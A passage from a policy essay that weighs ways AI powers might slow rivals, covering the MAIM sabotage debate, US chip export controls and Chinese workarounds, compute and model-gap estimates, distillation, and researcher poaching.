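Mazarr doubts that there will be a decisive moment. Superintelligence, Mazarr argues, will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, and scientific discoveries and new products will take years to turn into power. If so, states would have less reason to strike, but they would also find it harder to choose when. The argument is weakest if AI research speeds up sharply, since even a short lead could then matter a great deal. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's essay describes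 stealing a rival's model weights as arguably a form of maiming, because theft narrows the gap in capability even if it doesn't damage the rival's program.

### Could sabotage start a war?

Sabotage between nuclear powers could escalate even if the attacker intended only limited damage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore decide that living with American superintelligence is less dangerous than trying to prevent it. A missile strike would be riskier still because, as Delaney observes, China does not seem able to hit the United States with long-range missiles that Washington would know were non-nuclear.

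Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The RAND commentary warns that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the state that seeks dominance. They regard a bid for total superiority as a possible act of war and sabotage as self-defense, and they compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. The moral argument may be sound, but we can't predict from it how the target would react. Iran is also not a close parallel, because it had no nuclear weapons to use in response to an attack, whereas the United States and China both do.

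Mazarr also thinks that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Second-strike capability kept the nuclear peace by leaving neither side anything to gain from attacking, whereas under MAIM states would keep the peace by standing ready to strike first. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China instead promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and that they disperse, conceal and harden their data centers so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND proposal, also relies on making the AI industry more resilient.

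Hardening data centers is nearly the opposite of what MAIM recommends. It would give rivals less reason to attack, but it would also make a reckless project harder to stop. Which effect matters more depends on whether war or uncontrolled superintelligence would be worse, and on how likely each is.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

States already conduct cyberattacks on one another, so a threat of more is easy to believe, but threats of missile strikes are less convincing. Barnett and Scher note that past sabotage of rival technology has typically taken place in wartime, and Delaney points out that China has issued many "final warnings" without following through. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand the stakes, just as MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930 but later became accepted wisdom. Delaney agrees that the strategic logic is strong but thinks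 governments may find it psychologically and institutionally hard to act on.

A Chinese attack on American AI might be easier to imagine if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. In peacetime, the attacks states are most willing to carry out may also be the ones a rival recovers from most easily.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) examines a scheme that would remove many of the practical obstacles to an attack. Plan A, proposed by the AI Futures Project, is a deal in which the United States and China pause AI software progress from about 2030 but keep adding compute. To discourage cheating, each country would put its data centers where the other could easily destroy them, with nearly all American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep running.

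The added compute would leave very little time to respond. Forethought calculates that total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033. If the deal then broke down, an intelligence explosion would run about 25 times as fast as without the extra compute, so one that would have taken a year might take two weeks. By 2040 it might take less than a day. A government that spent a few days checking the evidence and debating a response could act too late.

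Forethought worries most about whether a government would carry out its threat. Suppose the United States breaks the deal. If China destroys American data centers as threatened, the United States would destroy China's in return. Both countries would keep their data centers if China joined the race instead. The economic damage from carrying out the threat would be certain, immediate and enormous.

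China might not improve its position by attacking. The United States could copy its model weights and algorithms to safety before its data centers were destroyed. Both countries would also have chips in storage, and the United States would have far more of them. In Forethought's example for 2040, China starts with about half as much compute as the United States and ends up with about a tenth as much. To prevent rapid rebuilding, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots. If the United States retaliated in kind, both countries would lose most of their physical economies.

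A third power makes the threat even harder to organize. Forethought expects that if Europe reached the frontier, some European data centers would be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could not destroy all of Europe's compute by itself, and China and Europe might break the deal together. In a truel, by contrast, each player can shoot at either of the others without help.

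One possible fix is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centers without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but it would also leave nobody to catch a false alarm.

Forethought's argument does not fully apply to MAIM, which does not require an attacker to give up its own data centers. The attacker might lose them to retaliation, though, and its targets would be on the rival's home soil instead of in a third country.

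### How likely is a delay of six months?

Delaney has tried to put numbers on the whole argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the potential attacker. The estimate rests on three premises:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
- If so, China takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60 percent).
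- If both of those hold, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives roughly 25 percent, which Delaney describes as the chance that such attacks or threats slow AI development by six months or more. But the second premise already includes a six-month delay, so the first two alone give a 42 percent chance of one. The 25 percent figure is better read as the chance that China imposes such a delay and the United States then gives way. Neither figure includes the chance that the United States slows down in advance and China never has to attack.

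These are one analyst's judgments, and readers of the review disagreed with them in both directions. One doubted that Chinese leaders would ever be sure enough of their own downfall to risk a war over it. Another put the chance of successful low-level sabotage at about 60 percent and the chance that China would escalate to direct strikes at only about 20 percent.

Even the more optimistic reader expected sabotage to delay superintelligence by a few years at most. If training keeps getting about three times more efficient each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years. At that price, a country could train a dangerous model at a secret site, and its rivals might not find out until the run was well under way or finished.

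## Can chip export controls shut a rival out?

Export controls are the longest-running attempt by one AI power to slow another. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep China from getting the chips it needs for frontier AI, so there are four years of evidence about how much the controls slow a rival and how the rival recovers. The policy also carries far less risk of war than the sabotage MAIM relies on.

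### What the United States restricts

Exporters need a license to send China advanced AI chips, the machines that make them, or the fast memory that sits beside them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, has mostly applied a presumption of denial to license applications, meaning it refuses them unless there is a strong reason to approve. The controls also cover many goods that foreign companies make with American technology, which lets Washington stop a Taiwanese factory from making chips for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

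The first broad rule, issued on October 7, 2022, covered advanced chips, computers that contain them, and chipmaking equipment. Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, which exchanged data with other chips slowly enough to stay within the limits. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted those chips too and required licenses for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The license requirement still applied in 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In December 2024, the bureau added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to an AI processor, to the controls and tightened the limits on chipmaking machines.

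Since then the policy has moved back and forth. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration decided not to enforce. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and in July it reversed that decision. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20, ostensibly to promote domestic chips.

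A larger reversal came on December 8, 2025, when the administration announced it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calls the H200 the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15. The bureau now reviews applications case by case for chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000. This is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than six times as much as the H20, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well over the limit.

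Under the new policy, shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half of what American customers have received, a U.S. laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders. License applications for exports to Chinese companies' data centers in other countries still face a presumption of denial.

Few H200s have reached the Chinese mainland under this policy. In July 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that the quantity so far was trivial (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By late August ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, according to Reuters (2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*). By then Beijing itself was holding the chips back. It approves imports case by case, and each company must keep most of its American-licensed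 allowance, up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In November an estimated 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong, according to EconoTimes (2026, *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment*). The price quoted on the mainland for an eight-chip server had roughly tripled in a year, which suggests that Chinese buyers still badly want the chips.

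### How China gets around the controls

Smugglers have supplied perhaps a third of the AI compute in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled total at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A company outside China typically orders servers as if for its own use, then sends them to China. Brokers there, where reselling the servers is legal, find buyers.

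Epoch AI estimated this flow in two ways. It scaled up the smuggling found in court cases and news reports about missing servers to allow for undetected schemes, which gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but the first depends on a guess that investigators detect about a quarter of the smuggling, and the true share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips. Customs records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

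Chinese companies can also rent chips that never enter China, which was generally legal until November 2026. The amount they rent is unknown because cloud providers do not publish it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that American cloud companies own, subtracts what American AI developers use, and gets a range of 670,000 to 9 million. China could conceivably rent as much as the upper figure, but it probably rents far less.

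On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department moved to require data centers and chip exporters to check whether their customers belong to companies from countries under American arms embargoes, including China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The new rule also requires exporters to get licenses to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the department considers likely transit points. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get them. Because the rule works through licenses for shipments, its effect on chips already installed abroad is harder to predict. Still, rented compute is more exposed than smuggled compute, since the owner can cut off a customer overnight.

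Finally, Chinese companies bought heavily before each new restriction. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent spent billions of dollars hoarding Nvidia chips, according to TechCentral. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the October 2023 rules. Huawei also stockpiled chip components, which have kept its production going.

### How much compute does China have?

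Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5 percent to an eighth, depending mainly on what they include. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, counting the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips they had bought, and that their share had fallen over time. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips would bring this to between 8 and 9 percent. Epoch AI's analysis of customs and production data puts about 10 percent of the compute sold since 2022 in China and 72 percent in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts rented chips and estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents (with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million), or about an eighth of the world total.

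The difference also shows in individual data centers. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, 7 percent as much as the largest American site, Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, a fifth of what the New Carlisle data center already has.

China's own chips fall far short of filling the gap. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, also does only about half as much arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is about 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4 percent as much compute.

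Memory limits Huawei's production most. A modern AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data, and China makes little of the high-bandwidth memory that shortens the wait. Epoch AI's breakdown of the 1.5 million chips shows how Huawei copes:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, more plentiful Chinese memory |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung memory and memory smuggled in 2025 |
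| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to run out during 2026. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM in 2028 as China could supply, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

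Memory should become less of a constraint as Chinese factories expand, but the processors will matter more. To print smaller transistors, a chipmaker needs advanced lithography machines, which draw circuits on silicon with light. China cannot buy the best ones, and Epoch AI doubts that China will build its own before 2030. Until then, Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Huawei plans to make up for this by putting more silicon in each package, linking more chips together and, from 2030, stacking layers of circuits. Nvidia is doing similar things with better transistors, so Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind.

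The recovery formulas give a rough estimate of how the controls would affect China's lag in compute over time. Suppose China had about 2 million H100-equivalents within its borders at the start of 2026, and that without the controls its compute would have grown 2.6-fold a year, like the world's. With Huawei's output alone, its compute would grow by 44 percent a year, and its lag would grow by about seven months a year. If smugglers also brought in as many chips as they did in 2025, about 480,000 H100-equivalents, and Beijing released the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, the lag would still grow by three or four months a year. These estimates exclude other Chinese chipmakers and the compute China rents.

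Some Chinese developers have openly acknowledged a chip shortage. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model (2025) attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said there is "no need to worry" because clusters of weaker chips can match the best. That works for some tasks, but SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model. Part of the difficulty is software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that programs for Chinese chips are less stable and less well documented than Nvidia's, so developers will probably keep preferring Western chips when they can get them.

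### How far behind are Chinese models?

The best Chinese models are only months behind the leading ones, even though China's program has a tenth or less of the world's compute. On Epoch AI's general index of model capability, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI make the leading open-weight models, so this gap roughly shows how far behind China is.

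How far open-weight models trail the frontier depends on the skill and the test. For cyber skills, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026 (*Open-weight models*). The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, which makes it look closer to the frontier than it is. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found that open models trailed the frontier by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. It also found that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and had grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, found instead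 that the gap peaked near ten months in December 2024 and fell to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. None of these tests includes the unreleased models that American companies use internally.

The gap between Chinese and American developers may be larger or smaller than the lag that the controls have caused. If Chinese developers would have drawn level without the controls, the two are equal, at something like three to ten months. If they would have been behind anyway, the controls have caused a shorter lag than that, and if they would have been ahead, a longer one. No one can observe what would have happened without the controls, so anyone who claims that they have failed because the gap is small, or worked because a gap exists, is assuming something they cannot show.

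### Why is the model gap so much smaller than the compute gap?

One reason is that training a frontier model takes only a small part of a country's compute. After idle time, an H100 can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in a training run, or about 3 × 10²¹ over three months. A run the size of Grok 4's would therefore need roughly 160,000 H100s for three months, and China has more than ten times that much compute. The 10 percent figure also compares whole countries, but companies train the models. Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, and it puts OpenAI's total at around 1.7 million H100-equivalents, somewhat less than China's. China's chips are spread across many companies, but its government could concentrate them.

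A shortage of compute matters more for the work before and after the main training run than for the run itself. Developers need chips to test ideas before committing to a large run, and to serve customers afterward. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, by Epoch AI's count. Weak revenue has other causes too, but a company short of chips cannot serve many users, and low earnings leave less money for the next data center.

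Compute for the largest training runs has also grown fivefold a year. If capability depended on training compute alone, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 17 months behind, the time compute takes to grow tenfold at that rate. The actual gap is much shorter, so Chinese developers must be training with more than a tenth of the leaders' compute, getting more capability from the compute they have, or, probably, both. They have good reason to use compute efficiently, and they can start from methods that others have shown to work. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, unveiled in July 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in some tests with far less computing power, according to the German broadcaster DW.

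Another explanation, from American companies and officials, is that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) summarizes the allegations against each, including that Moonshot used outputs from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 and that Alibaba used several Claude models and GPT-5 to improve its Qwen models.

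Distillation is widespread in China. A Reuters review of papers and patents, which MyJoyOnline carried, found that researchers linked to the Chinese military use it to build small, specialized models that run on modest hardware.

TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* argues that distillation gets around chip controls because someone else has already paid for the expensive part of training. This holds for small, specialized models, but less so for frontier ones. If each of the 16 million exchanges ran to 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the total would be 80 billion tokens, or about half a percent of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2. A developer still needs chips to build a model strong enough to learn much from such data. Distillation is more useful in the later stages of training, when a modest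 number of good examples can teach a model to reason or use tools.

Distillation also keeps a developer dependent on its rival. A model that learns from Claude's answers will tend to stay behind Claude, and American companies can try to block the accounts used to collect those answers. An analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai predicts that Washington will use the dispute to extend export controls from chips to models and algorithms. If those controls worked, Chinese developers would lose some of the help that has kept their models close to American ones while the gap in compute has grown.

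### Will the controls compound or wear off?

People who favor the controls think their effects will build up. McGuire argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the United States should therefore keep the controls. Epoch AI's forecasts support the claim about Huawei, since they show its chips improving but Nvidia's improving at least as fast. If AI systems took over most AI research, compute would matter even more, and a gap that sets China back a few months today could set it back much further.

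Critics reply that the controls have created a protected market for Chinese chipmakers and will eventually end China's dependence. Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025, according to the analyst firm Futurum's *Escape Velocity*. Futurum expects China to become self-sufficient in ordinary memory by 2027, in advanced high-bandwidth memory by 2028, and in AI processors in 2027 or 2028. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them.

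Both sides can cite real growth and shortages. An industry can grow 14-fold and still be small if it started from very little, and revenue overstates progress when customers have few alternatives. Huawei's growth also relied on foreign parts, including processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, which will be hard to replace once they run out. For the next two or three years, Epoch AI's estimates are more convincing because they account for the memory each chip needs. Forecasts for the 2030s are much less reliable because they depend on whether Chinese engineers can build machines that only a few foreign companies have managed to make.

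It is less clear how much the controls caused China's push for domestic chips, since China was developing its own well before 2022. The Institute for Progress argues that Beijing will guarantee demand for Huawei's chips whatever Washington sells, so American exports would add to China's compute without slowing its chipmakers. Beijing's response to the H20 and H200 supports this. It restricted imports when Washington relaxed the controls, which would have been unnecessary if the controls alone were pushing Chinese companies toward domestic chips. But four years of changing American rules have also given Beijing a good reason not to rely on American suppliers, and selling H200s now may not undo that.

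The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. If the contest ends before about 2030, China will probably have to compete with much less compute than the United States. If it lasts well into the 2030s, the controls may have helped create a rival that no longer needs American technology.

### What can China do in return?

China can restrict exports too. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that go into strong magnets and many electronics. After Washington tightened its chip rules in 2025, Beijing cut off supplies of rare earths and magnets to the United States. SemiAnalysis reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restore those supplies.

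The same thing happened later that year. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China announced much broader rare-earth controls in October, and the two governments then agreed to a truce. Washington suspended its rule until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), and Beijing suspended its new controls for a year. Neither shortage came close to stopping American AI development, but with the rare-earth controls China quickly made Washington withdraw its own measures, whereas a player who has been hit in a truel can no longer put pressure on the shooter.

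### Delay or removal?

Four years of export controls have not shut China out. Its best models are only months behind the public frontier, and its total compute is still growing. The controls mostly limit future growth, because they cut the supply of new chips but leave existing ones running. In principle the damage should increase every year, as in the earlier example where an attacker takes new chips and spares the old. In practice, smuggling, renting and Huawei's production have replaced a good part of the loss.

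Washington has also struggled to keep up the pressure. It has had to issue new rules almost every year to close gaps in the old ones, and it has twice let Nvidia sell chips it had restricted. It also needs help from allies, because Dutch and Japanese companies make many of the machines that China cannot buy, and South Korean companies make most of the memory. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain, so tighter controls could do more damage. But the controls would have to hold until the contest was over, and nobody knows when that will be.

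Export controls could still effectively remove China from the contest if a decisive stage of AI research came soon and depended heavily on compute. China might then enter that stage only a few months behind but be unable to keep up. This is plausible, but it requires the finish line that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt exists.

A third country would be easier to shut out than China. China has Huawei, SMIC and a government willing to pay for a domestic industry, while a Gulf state that wanted its own frontier program would have to import nearly all its chips. If Washington refused to license chip exports to that state, and TSMC and the memory makers complied, it could become unable to compete within a few years as its existing chips became obsolete. Its best alternative might be to buy from China, once Chinese chipmakers had chips to spare.

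## Does hiring away researchers cripple a rival?

People who know how to train a frontier model are scarcer than data centers, which take months or years to build. Hiring them away is legal and carries almost no risk of war. A hit in a truel benefits the shooter only by removing an opponent, whereas a company that hires a rival's researcher gains the researcher.

When a researcher leaves OpenAI for Meta, the United States has as many researchers as before, so the move matters only if the rivals are companies. Moves between countries change the balance between states, but they are slower and rarer because they involve visas, families and sometimes a government that wants to keep its experts at home.

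### What does a researcher take along?

Much of what a frontier researcher knows has never appeared in a paper. Some of it is skill learned through practice, such as noticing early that a training run is going wrong or judging which experiment deserves scarce compute. A researcher also knows the employer's unpublished methods and which promising ideas failed, and this knowledge can save a new employer months of costly experiments. Trade-secret law forbids taking documents, but nobody can easily police what a person remembers. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, generally does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

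Companies are already in court over the difference between an employee's experience and a former employer's secrets. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates.

A lab whose researcher is hired away keeps its chips, model weights, code, data and records of past experiments. It usually keeps the methods too, because the researcher's colleagues know them. It loses the researcher's future work, and perhaps some of the people who would have joined or stayed to work with that person. Axios reports that frequent departures also interrupt projects and unsettle other employees.

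If the people who leave did a tenth of a company's research, and the company needs six months to replace them, it would lose a tenth of six months' progress, or about 18 days. If it never replaced them, it would fall behind by a little over a month each year. To fall six months behind in one year, it would have to lose half its research capacity and replace none of it. A few exceptional people might account for a tenth of a company's research, but they are unlikely to account for half.

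### Did Meta's hiring spree hurt OpenAI?

The largest test so far began in mid-2025, when Meta set out to hire a research team after a lukewarm reception for its Llama 4 model. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta offered top researchers up to $300 million over four years, and The Decoder (2025) reported that at least ten such offers went to OpenAI employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of $100 million signing bonuses in an interview cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). But Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that the $100 million was total compensation and that only some new hires had been offered it, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*.

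Meta also invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI to bring over its founder, Alexandr Wang, and members of his team. Meta hired at least 16 scientists and engineers from other companies. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told staff it felt as if "someone has broken into our home and stolen something," according to eMarketer.

Gizmodo reported that at least three researchers resigned from Meta's new lab within about two months of the hiring spree, and that two of them returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta.

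The lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. In October, about 15 months after the hiring spree, it released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full. Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Chen, 2026, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*). Another testing company, Vals, ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks (Forlini, 2026, *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*).

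The new researchers probably helped, but nobody can separate their contribution from the effect of Meta's spending on compute. Meta planned $145 billion of capital spending for 2026, twice as much as in 2025. It trained the Wonder models in a gigawatt-scale data center called Prometheus (Fried 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). A company with the same recruits and far fewer chips might not have caught up.

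OpenAI stayed at the frontier. It might have moved faster with the people it lost, so the comparison does not rule out a lag of weeks or even a few months. But OpenAI could also recruit. Axios reports that in July 2026 OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, a prominent Google researcher, while John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, left Google for Anthropic. Meta's hiring spree was mainly an attempt to catch up, and it seems to have brought Meta to the frontier without pushing any competitor out.

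### Are small companies easier to disable?

A company with a few dozen researchers can lose a large share of its talent in a week. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has come close. Its cofounder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in late 2025. In January 2026 Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) names two more departures. Lilian Weng left in July, reportedly also for OpenAI, and was the fourth cofounder to leave within a year.

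Such startups have trouble matching the pay that larger rivals offer, but this one stayed open after losing founders. According to The Next Web (2026), Murati was still chief executive and John Schulman chief scientist as of April 2026, and Soumith Chintala, who created the widely used AI software PyTorch, had come from Meta to run the startup's technology.

Inflection AI is a clearer case of hiring that removed a competitor. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its roughly 70 employees, and agreed to pay about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection gave up on building frontier models and turned to selling software to businesses. Hiring can therefore disable a competitor, at least one this small. But Inflection accepted a deal that compensated its investors, so this was closer to a takeover than to an attack. A company with thousands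 of employees, or a state, would be much harder to disable this way.

### Where do AI researchers train and work?

Chinese researchers have long done much of the AI work at American institutions, so the United States could lose many people to China. So far it has kept most of them. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 researchers who had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere.

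The ten who left may matter more than one would expect from such a small group. Two of them founded startups and two took leading roles at large technology companies. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. More recently, Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at Tencent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

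A larger change has taken place among researchers who never leave China. Researchers with first degrees from China made up 29 percent of NeurIPS authors in 2019, nearly half in 2022 and about half in 2025. From 2019 to 2022, the share of authors at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 percent, while the share at Chinese ones rose from 11 to 28 percent. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that by 2025 nearly 70 percent of the researchers with Chinese first degrees had stayed in China, about twice the 2019 share.

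Conference paper counts are an imperfect guide to frontier AI, because the leading companies publish little of their best work. But the counts do show how many trained people a program can draw on, and China's supply of these people depends less and less on the United States.

In a June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart examined the 356 people credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose careers they could trace, 145 (53.5 percent) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had some American affiliation, and most of those now work in China. Thirty-one people appear on all seven papers, the same number that appeared on all five in the 2025 version of the study, which suggests that DeepSeek has kept its core team.

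Johnston and Zegart also found that 70 percent of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This is weak evidence of how many Chinese researchers go home, because anyone who wrote a DeepSeek paper was already likely to work in China. Sheehan and Zhuang, who found that 87 of 100 stayed in the United States, started with people working there, so the two findings don't conflict.

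The 53.5 percent figure matters more for an American attempt to hire away DeepSeek's people. These researchers have no American degree or former American employer, so recruiters would have fewer ties to work with. Beijing would also have to consent.

### Can a state keep its researchers?

China has begun to restrict AI researchers from going abroad, somewhat as the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. In March 2026 Chinese authorities barred two founders of the AI startup Manus from leaving the country while they examined its $2 billion sale to Meta, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Beijing eventually forced Meta to undo the purchase. Nusca (2026) reports in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* that by May, leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad.

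The controls have since widened. On September 15 China began enforcing rules that allow exit bans on people who endanger its industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Later that month Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), which summarizes the report, adds that ambitious people may emigrate early in their careers to avoid the restrictions.

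Exit controls make it hard for a foreign company to poach a known expert, and a target in a truel has no comparable defense. Exit controls are less effective against a slow loss of students, because a government cannot yet tell which of them will be important.

Russia lost many more people after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. That December its digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists were abroad, roughly a tenth of the industry's workforce. He said about 80 percent of them still worked for Russian companies. The Dutch parent of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, sold its Russian business in 2024 and became Nebius, which rents out AI compute in the West.

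Russia's weakness in AI is poor evidence of how the departures affected it. Russia has no model near the frontier, but it had none before the war either, and sanctions cut its supply of advanced chips at about the same time as the departures.

### What happened to German science after 1933?

Historical evidence can separate the loss of people from the loss of equipment better than any AI case. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German and Austrian universities from 1933 on, and Allied bombing destroyed many university buildings about a decade later. Economist Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016) compares how the two losses affected research in physics, chemistry and mathematics between 1925 and 1980.

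Such a comparison would ordinarily be misleading, because good departments attract both good scientists and money for buildings while declining ones lose both, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. The dismissals and the bombing avoid much of this problem, because the Nazis chose their victims by ancestry and politics, and bombs fell on science buildings largely by chance. Some departments lost more than half their scientists and others none, and the damage to buildings ranged just as widely, so Waldinger could compare the output of hard-hit departments with that of departments that had escaped, before and after each shock.

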